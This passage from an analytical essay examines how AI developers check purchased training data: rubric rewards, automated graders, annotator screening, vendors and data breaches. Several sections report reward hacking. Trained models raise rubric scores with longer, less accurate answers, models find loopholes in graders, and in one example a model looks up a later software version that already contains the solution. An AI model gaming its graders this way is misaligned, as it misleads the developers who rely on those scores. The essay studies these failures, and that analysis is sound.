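A perfect grader wouldn't remove the problem, because a rubric may leave out things that matter. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel members to compare a model's medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when judging without them.

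On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The answers were longer and contained more false claims, probably because 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something. It's easy to list facts that a good answer should mention but almost impossible to list every false statement it should avoid, so a model can raise its score by saying more.

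Models wrote these rubrics, but physicians' rubrics have a similar imbalance. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 76.1 percent of HealthBench's weight as rewarding inclusion. A model can therefore score better on HealthBench while giving longer and less accurate answers. This casts some doubt on the 31 percent gain that Gunjal and colleagues report, though their multiple-choice result doesn't have this weakness.

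A stronger grader still helped. The panel's rubric-free ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science. The panel's judges are all language models, however, and might penalize long answers more than doctors or patients would. The experiment shows that rubric scores can rise while another measure of quality falls, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment with independent human experts.

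### A trial with human experts

Human experts did judge the results in one experiment and mostly approved. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. A language model extracted the goals and rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the original Qwen model graded the plans. After training, 25 machine-learning experts compared the original and trained models' plans for 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal.

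The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70 percent of comparisons and gave them an average score of 7.89 out of 10, up from 7.31. They thought its plans were sounder and met the stated requirements better. But they preferred the trained model's plans on feasibility in only 36.4 percent of comparisons and on clarity in 43.7 percent. The grader was poor at detecting unnecessary cost and effort, so the model learned to write more complicated plans.

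All three experts agreed on only 33 of the goals, favouring the trained model on 31. If each expert had picked the trained model with a probability of 70 percent, regardless of the goal, the expected number of unanimous verdicts would be about 37, with 34 for the trained model. The experts therefore clearly preferred the trained model on average but showed almost no sign of agreeing about which particular plans were better, though possible ties make this calculation approximate.

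As a precaution, Goel and colleagues had also limited plans to 750 words, because earlier models had learned to write longer ones. After about 120 training steps, the model's score from its own grader kept rising while the score from a stronger grader began to diverge, so the team used the version from step 100. The experts judged that version, and their verdict doesn't show what they would have thought of a later one.

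### Coarse and fine scores

One clear advantage of a fine-grained score over pass or fail is that it can distinguish between failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a pass-or-fail reward to two plateaus with a cliff between them. A model on the lower plateau gets the same reward for a near miss as for a complete failure, so the reward gives it no direction for improvement.

The length of the rubric makes a large difference when a model is rewarded only for full marks. Suppose a model meets each criterion 80 percent of the time, independently, and attempts each task 16 times. With 17 criteria, all 16 attempts will fall short of full marks on about 69 percent of tasks, and the model will learn nothing from those tasks. With five criteria, this will almost never happen.

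Yet the most direct comparison favours the coarse reward. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compares three rewards for training a model on the same instruction-following task. The model scored 58.1 when rewarded only for meeting every criterion, 53.6 when rewarded for the fraction of criteria met, and 55.7 with an equal mixture of the two. Errors in grading individual criteria may add noise to the fraction. The coarse reward may also have done better because it matched how such benchmarks measure success, in which case the result may not apply to a medical answer, where partial credit can be useful. The training rubrics were also synthetic, according to Mehta and colleagues.

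Other comparisons give mixed results. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) replaced an exact-match reward with partial credit for overlapping words and changed nothing else. The average score over five question-answering benchmarks rose only from 48.0 to 48.2. Partial credit helped on factual questions but hurt on arithmetic and finance, where an answer with one wrong digit can still overlap almost completely with the right one. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a continuous score for factual accuracy led a model to write vaguer answers, while a yes-or-no reward preserved more detail. The evidence for this contrast consists of selected examples.

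Gunjal and colleagues got better results overall when the grader gave a single score based on the whole rubric than when it scored each criterion separately and added up the points. Results were much worse when the grader gave a single score without the rubric. Scoring all the criteria together may let the grader give less weight to a minor criterion or weigh one serious error more heavily than several small merits.

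Adding criteria to a rubric eventually stops helping. In image generation, *RubricRL* (2025) found that quality improved as the number of criteria rose from 4 to 10, then slipped at 12. In the rubrics that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reweighted, 11.3 percent of the criteria were duplicates and 7.2 percent concerned formatting. A developer who pays by the criterion may be paying for some that add no information.

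None of these experiments isolates the value of finer expert judgments. To do so, a developer could have specialists write one set of rubrics and train copies of the same model in three ways:

- with pass or fail on the criteria for serious errors
- with the full weighted score
- with the full score after shuffling the verdicts on the minor criteria at random

If the second model did no better than the third, the fine-grained part of the signal would be worthless. The training runs would need to use the same grader and computing budget, and each would need to be repeated several times. Other specialists would then compare the models' answers at several stages of training, without seeing the rubrics.

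Such a test would be affordable. Detecting a 55 percent preference would take about 780 comparisons. If each took an hour, at $90 an hour, the test would cost roughly $70,000. Comparing three pairs of models at four stages would cost about $850,000, less than a thousandth of OpenAI's planned budget for human data in 2025. Developers may well have run such tests privately.

### Expert criteria and automated graders

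Most of this research tests an automated grader, and often criteria that no expert wrote. The five main experiments on rubrics differ as follows.

| Experiment | Who wrote the criteria | Who graded during training | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Models, and physicians in one run | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini with physicians' rubrics, and a multiple-choice test |
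| Mehta and colleagues | Specialists | GPT-5 mini | Surge's own held-out tasks and outside benchmarks |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Models | GPT-4o mini or GPT-OSS-120B | Three other models, and HealthBench |
| Wang and colleagues | Physicians, in the HealthBench runs | Qwen3.5-27B with planted biases | HealthBench and other benchmarks |
| Goel and colleagues | A model, from published papers | A copy of the original model | 25 human experts |

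The gains at Surge and in Gunjal and colleagues' physician run directly support paying for expert-written criteria rather than a bare score. They don't support paying for them over criteria that a model writes from a good reference answer. Mehta and colleagues cite work that found model-written rubrics about 27 points less accurate than human-written ones when used with the same grader. That work tested rubrics for judging finished answers, and the two kinds may differ less as training signals.

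The evidence of harm applies mainly to the models that grade answers against the rubrics. Planted biases, credit for half-met criteria and persuasive non-answers all lead to errors by these graders, which more reliable specialists could prevent only by writing criteria that are harder to misread. Physicians' rubrics, however, also tend to reward answers for what they include. Specialists could counter this by checking a trained model's answers for new faults and adding penalties, but they would have to be paid throughout training instead of only at the start.

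## What buyers do about unreliable data

A developer has little reason to pay for checks if it will buy data regardless of its reliability, as Anthropic came fairly close to doing in 2022. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic didn't select annotators by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality in its early RLHF work, and it banned only a few whose work was very poor. Its researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

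This bet about cost was reasonable if most mistakes were random, but it would not have helped with shared errors. Data firms and research teams now use a series of checks that catch different mistakes, but nearly all of these checks have trouble with shared errors.

### Screening and trial tasks

Mercor begins with a 20-minute video interview in which an AI voice agent asks candidates about their résumés and skills, according to Contrary Research. For some roles, candidates first analyse a model's answers in writing, using rubrics. This should catch people who can't explain their own field. But candidates can retake the interview up to three times. If an unqualified candidate had a 20 percent chance of passing each time, their chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts would be 59 percent.

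A genuine expert may also have the wrong specialty for the task. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson* how Thomson Reuters developed a model for legal, tax and news work. They warn that an experienced cardiologist may not be proficient in radiology, and that law and finance are similarly specialized.

Credentials don't help if the people who hold them don't do the work. Casilli (2025), in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, alleges that Scale recruited thousands of highly qualified "AI tutors" and left them idle for months while workers on minimal wages kept doing the tasks. Casilli, a critic of the industry, cites an investigation by Africa Uncensored and interprets the hiring as window dressing for investors. A buyer could detect such a substitution only by finding out who had graded each answer.

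Trial tasks test annotators on the kind of work they will be doing. For a dataset of people's preferences, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) required every annotator to complete ten practice tasks. No group could start the real work until it had passed at least 85 percent of its attention tests. Trials catch people who misunderstand the task, but someone who passes may still work carelessly later. The project eventually removed more than 350 annotators who failed multiple checks.

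### Items with known answers

An attention test tells the annotator which answer to select, so anyone who reads it will pass. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three of these tests in every batch of 30 posts and excluded annotators who failed two. Someone who read only half the posts, and failed every test they skipped, would still have a 50 percent chance of avoiding exclusion.

Annotators who read carefully can still judge badly. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, one annotator passed the attention tests but barely agreed with the others about whether comments were negative (average kappa 0.13). The researchers knew to exclude this person only because they had also measured agreement.

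A harder version of this check uses real tasks that an expert has already answered. This tests judgment, but it requires a settled answer, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preference data often has none. It also depends on the answer key being correct. If a rule changed last year and the expert didn't know, an annotator who did know will fail the item, and the check may remove someone who could have corrected the mistake.

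### Overlapping judgments

Buyers can have several people judge the same item. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents should handle private information, collected at least two judgments for each training item and more when there was no clear majority. Annotators had to explain their choices, and a language model flagged poor explanations. People then reviewed the annotators with many flags, and the team deleted all the work of those it confirmed as careless.

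This catches individual carelessness well. But if the first two annotators make the same mistake, nobody asks for a third opinion.

Some teams go further and remove people until the rest agree. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a study of commonsense judgments about duration, repeatedly filtered its crowd workers until each batch reached 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic on the same scale as kappa. The final average was 0.68, partly because of the filtering itself. If three of five lawyers apply an outdated rule and the other two know the current one, removing those two produces perfect agreement on the wrong answer.

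### The Thomson workflow

Chen and colleagues combine several checks, starting with the instructions, in a workflow designed to use little expert time. They cite research that found flaws such as ambiguous definitions or missing edge cases in 77 percent of evaluation guidelines from major language-processing conferences and journals. To avoid such flaws, a language model drafts the guideline, a person revises it against a list of eight kinds of flaw, and a model checks for any that remain.

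Experts then label a small batch, chosen to include unusual and difficult cases. They first work independently, so that nobody defers to a colleague, then discuss their differences and improve the guideline. After they label the full set, the team measures agreement and sends back only the disputed items. If two experts still disagree, a neutral third expert decides, so that neither can win by being more stubborn.

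The procedure should remove many misunderstandings, though the description includes no figures for how much agreement improved. Items on which the experts agree don't go back for discussion, so mistakes they share stay in the data. Suppose two experts each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make independent mistakes. They disagree on 32 percent of the questions and are both wrong on 4 percent. Even if discussion settles every dispute correctly, the wrong answers to that 4 percent remain. If their mistakes always coincided, they would never disagree, and wrong answers to 20 percent of the questions would remain.

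The discussions can also create shared errors, because experts who agree on a wrong interpretation in the first batch will apply it to the rest. Buyers could check for these errors cheaply by giving a random sample of the agreed items to an expert who took no part in the discussions.

### Peer review

According to circe, other mathematicians on Outlier must approve every problem and its answer. Reviewing pays less than writing problems, which seems misplaced, since finding a subtle mistake in someone else's mathematics may well be harder.

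The best public figures on rework come from *Finch* (2025), a benchmark of finance and accounting tasks. One person proposed each task and usually two others reviewed it. About 40 percent of the tasks needed at least one revision, and more than 20 went through three or more rounds of checking. The whole process took over 700 hours. Some revisions were presumably minor, but the rate suggests that a vendor who skipped review would deliver a lot of flawed work. Three of the team's five members had backgrounds only in computer science, so most of the possible reviewers could have missed some accounting mistakes.

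### Difficulty filters

One way to check a task in a training environment is to measure how often a model solves it. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for an Epoch AI newsletter. Several wanted a model to succeed on at least 2 or 3 percent of its attempts at a task, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never solves may be impossible. A second expert can test this with a blind solve, attempting the task without seeing the answer.

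The filter also removes some good tasks. A model that solves a task 2 percent of the time has a 27 percent chance of failing all 64 attempts and a 7.5 percent chance of failing all 128.

A more serious problem is that a bad task can look ideal. If the model finds a loophole in the grader once in 64 attempts, the task appears difficult but possible, which is what the developer wants. A task with a wrong answer key also passes if the model occasionally makes the same mistake as the expert. Pass rates can't reveal either problem, so somebody has to read the successful attempts.

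Programming allows stricter filters. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks built automatically from real software changes. A task is valid only if at least one test fails before the change, every failing test passes afterwards and nothing else breaks. Only 21,336 of 450,000 changes, fewer than 5 percent, became tasks, though the filters rejected many for reasons unrelated to errors, such as affecting only one file. The process removes tasks that don't work but can't detect whether the tests would accept badly designed code.

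### Audits by the developer

Finally, a developer can check the data it receives. Chen and colleagues had a language model extract grading criteria from reference answers to legal questions, then asked experts to check every criterion. The experts revised 11.95 percent of the criteria and discarded 0.7 percent. They changed nothing for 54.5 percent of the questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that light spot checks are enough for the extraction step. But if a reference answer misstates the law, criteria accurately extracted from it will contain the same mistake.

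A developer can also train a model on a small batch of data and see whether the model improves. The common practice of pausing after a batch makes this possible. This is the most valuable check because it can expose bad data that every reviewer approved, but it depends on how the developer measures improvement. If the rubrics and the benchmark both reward long answers, the trial will look like a success even if the answers have only become longer.

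### What environment builders worry about

The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. In a programming task, for example, a careless setup may let the model look up a later version of the software that already contains the solution. One founder said it takes many rounds of revision to make a grader robust. Reward hacking remained a top concern even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

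The other main difficulty was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. Interviewees said it was easier to find experts than to manage them and check their work. A researcher at one of the newer AI developers wondered how to make sure that contractors weren't just using language models. Another complained that hastily built, buggy imitations of websites made many environments useless.

One founder said the firm's revenue was limited by how fast it could produce tasks of the required quality. That is hard to reconcile with buyers being indifferent to quality, because the firm could then have sold them its worse tasks too. Founders have an interest in describing their customers as demanding, and 18 anonymous people are not a representative sample, but researchers on the buying side described the same problems.

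But their concern with reliability is fairly narrow. Even a purely competitive developer has a financial reason to avoid graders that models can fool. The interviewees worried much more about such graders, and about contractors who cut corners, than about experts who honestly disagree. The closest they came to discussing finer differences in quality was one researcher's remark that several solutions may pass the same tests although some are better designed. The interviews are therefore good evidence that developers try to avoid broken tasks, but they provide little evidence about whether developers check the finer judgments they buy.

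### How developers choose what to buy

Demand is strongest where work is valuable and can be checked, which is why software engineering leads the market. A founder told Barber and Denain that AI developers prioritize work that is valuable and quantifiable, and predicted rapid growth in office tasks such as filing reports. This fits the view that buyers want signals they can trust.

Law is an awkward case because legal data sells well even though legal work is harder to verify. Developers seem to accept weaker checks when the work is valuable enough, as both the competition and coverage readings predict. But they may also be buying the parts of legal work that can be checked, such as whether a cited case exists. Sales figures by profession aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

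All the developers use more than one data supplier, which lets them compare quality and replace a poor supplier. Price seems to be at least as important a reason. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment firms because it wants competition to drive down costs. Anthropic also requires most of these firms to build environments in specified technical formats, and sometimes advises them on how to do it.

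Most of these firms have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Losing one could ruin them, so they have a strong incentive to pass whatever tests each customer uses, including flawed ones.

According to The Information, individual teams or researchers at some developers often make their own data contracts, worth from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, whereas OpenAI has a central data team. Where teams buy separately, one may reject a supplier that another team at the same developer still uses.

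Some developers are taking more of the work in-house. Barber and Denain report that they do this to avoid vendors' margins, keep their plans secret and use their own expertise in fields such as AI research. Only the last reason has much to do with quality. At Mercor's margins, a developer that employed the contractors directly could buy up to 50 percent more of their time, minus what it spent on recruiting and checking them. It would also have to do the quality control that it used to pay Mercor for.

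Developers also pay heavily for exclusivity. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive tasks and environments cost four to five times as much as those a vendor can resell. For a task that costs $500 without exclusivity, that would add $1,500 to $2,000, far more than the earlier $240 estimate of the value of avoiding faulty graders. This partly supports the competition reading, but much of the premium may simply compensate the vendor for lost resales.

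### Why customers left Scale

The largest known movement of customers had little to do with data quality. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, but pulled back after Meta invested in Scale that June. OpenAI began winding down its work with Scale at about the same time. Kourabi and Patel explain that developers wanted to keep Meta from seeing which data they needed most.

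The timing supports this, because Scale's data can't have become much worse in the few weeks around the deal. Scale's rivals say it already had quality problems, but Google was still planning to spend $200 million with Scale. Either the rivals exaggerated, or Google was willing to accept the problems.

Some customers came back, at least in part. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said in September 2025 that the company was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Feeding the machine*. Scale also said its data business had grown every month since the investment. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that Scale no longer served AI developers as much as before. Both claims could be true if the growth started from a low point after customers left.

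Better evidence of dissatisfaction comes from inside Meta. TechCrunch's *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI* cites several people who said that researchers in TBD Labs, the Meta group building its new models, considered Scale's data low quality and preferred Surge and Mercor. TBD Labs was using both firms. Meta's large stake in Scale gave it a financial interest in defending Scale's data, which makes the complaint more credible.

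Casilli overstates the case in describing Meta as shifting to Scale's competitors because Scale's data was substandard. Meta was already working with two of them, Surge and Mercor, before TBD Labs existed, according to TechCrunch. The researchers' preference for those companies is evidence that quality matters to the people who train models, but it doesn't show that Meta as a whole dropped a supplier for poor quality.

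### The Mercor breach

Meta paused its work with Mercor because of a security failure. In March 2026, hackers attacked Mercor through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. The attack exposed personal data and information about how developers train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A class action lawsuit affecting more than 40,000 people followed.

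After a data breach at Mercor, Meta paused all its projects with the firm indefinitely and other developers began reassessing their work with it, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026). Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach* reports that OpenAI investigated whether the breach had exposed its own datasets but continued its projects. Mercor's revenue kept growing without Meta. Secrecy was also at issue in a dispute over Mercor's Chinese customers. The founders of Micro1 and Scale criticised Mercor for selling these customers training data, and Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy American models, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

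Collecting data in-house doesn't remove the security risk. Meta began collecting detailed records of its employees' computer work in April 2026 to improve its models. It paused the programme in June after employee data became visible across the company, as TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026) reports.

These episodes show that developers act quickly when their secrets are at risk. They don't show that developers care more about secrecy than quality, because a breach gets news coverage that a researcher quietly dropping a careless vendor doesn't. Anthropic tried many start-ups and probably dropped some for bad work, but nobody has published a list of them.

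### Documented failures and what followed

AI-written work is the best-documented failure among contractors, such as the retail expert who asked chatbots how to defeat the model she was testing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* removed annotators who pasted in copied feedback or seemed to use AI for their written answers. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* banned AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged people who copied text from the task, but acknowledged that no procedure could completely rule out AI use.

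Contractors who get their answers from a chatbot are a worse problem than careless ones. If several ask the same chatbot, their answers will agree because they come from the same source, and checks based on agreement will treat them as reliable.

Companies usually respond to unreliable data by removing the worker who supplied it. circe's friend at Outlier was told that his account had been deactivated and that the company couldn't give details of the violation. He may have broken a rule, or an automated system may have made a mistake. Withholding the details makes it harder for cheats to learn how Outlier detects them, but it also prevents honest workers from learning from dismissals and leaves a wrongly dismissed expert with no way to correct the record.

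Haste is another common complaint. Dzieza describes a contractor who was told on a Sunday evening to sign a contract and join an onboarding call in 45 minutes, then worked until she couldn't stay awake. According to an account excerpted by Longreads, a screenwriter named Fowler was hired for and dismissed from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. She sometimes waited in a round-the-clock video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

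If Fowler's projects came one after another, they lasted less than two weeks on average. That leaves little time for the calibration Chen and colleagues recommend. They also found that a stable team of experts became more useful over time, noticing faults in data collection plans and suggesting new training tasks. Firms that replace people every few weeks lose this benefit, even if everyone they hire is excellent.

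These accounts come from a small number of workers, and people with bad experiences are more likely to talk to reporters. Still, the accounts are hard to reconcile with vendors' claims to be obsessive about quality. Vendors may check finished work carefully but give workers poor conditions, which would mean they pay for both the mistakes and the checks that find them.

### What isn't public

No large developer publishes how much of the data it buys is rejected, or why. Developers also don't disclose how much of their data budgets they spend on checking, or whether their contracts require vendors to redo or refund faulty work. The 40 percent revision rate in *Finch* is a poor substitute for a rejection rate because it describes a small research team's own drafts before release.

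Academic practice is no better a guide to what developers do, but it does show that a lack of reported checks is little evidence that none were done. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of research that used people to evaluate long texts, found that only 22 percent of papers described any procedure to ensure annotation quality, and only 6 percent described filtering out bad data. Some of the other teams must have checked their data without mentioning it, and developers have much stronger reasons to keep their methods secret.

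Rejection rates would be most informative if developers separated them by type of fault. A buyer might return many tasks with broken graders but never test whether experts agree on close comparisons, and so pay for reliability only where failures are obvious. Nearly all the conduct now on record is consistent with this, but it is also consistent with a developer that tests for every type of fault and doesn't publish the results.
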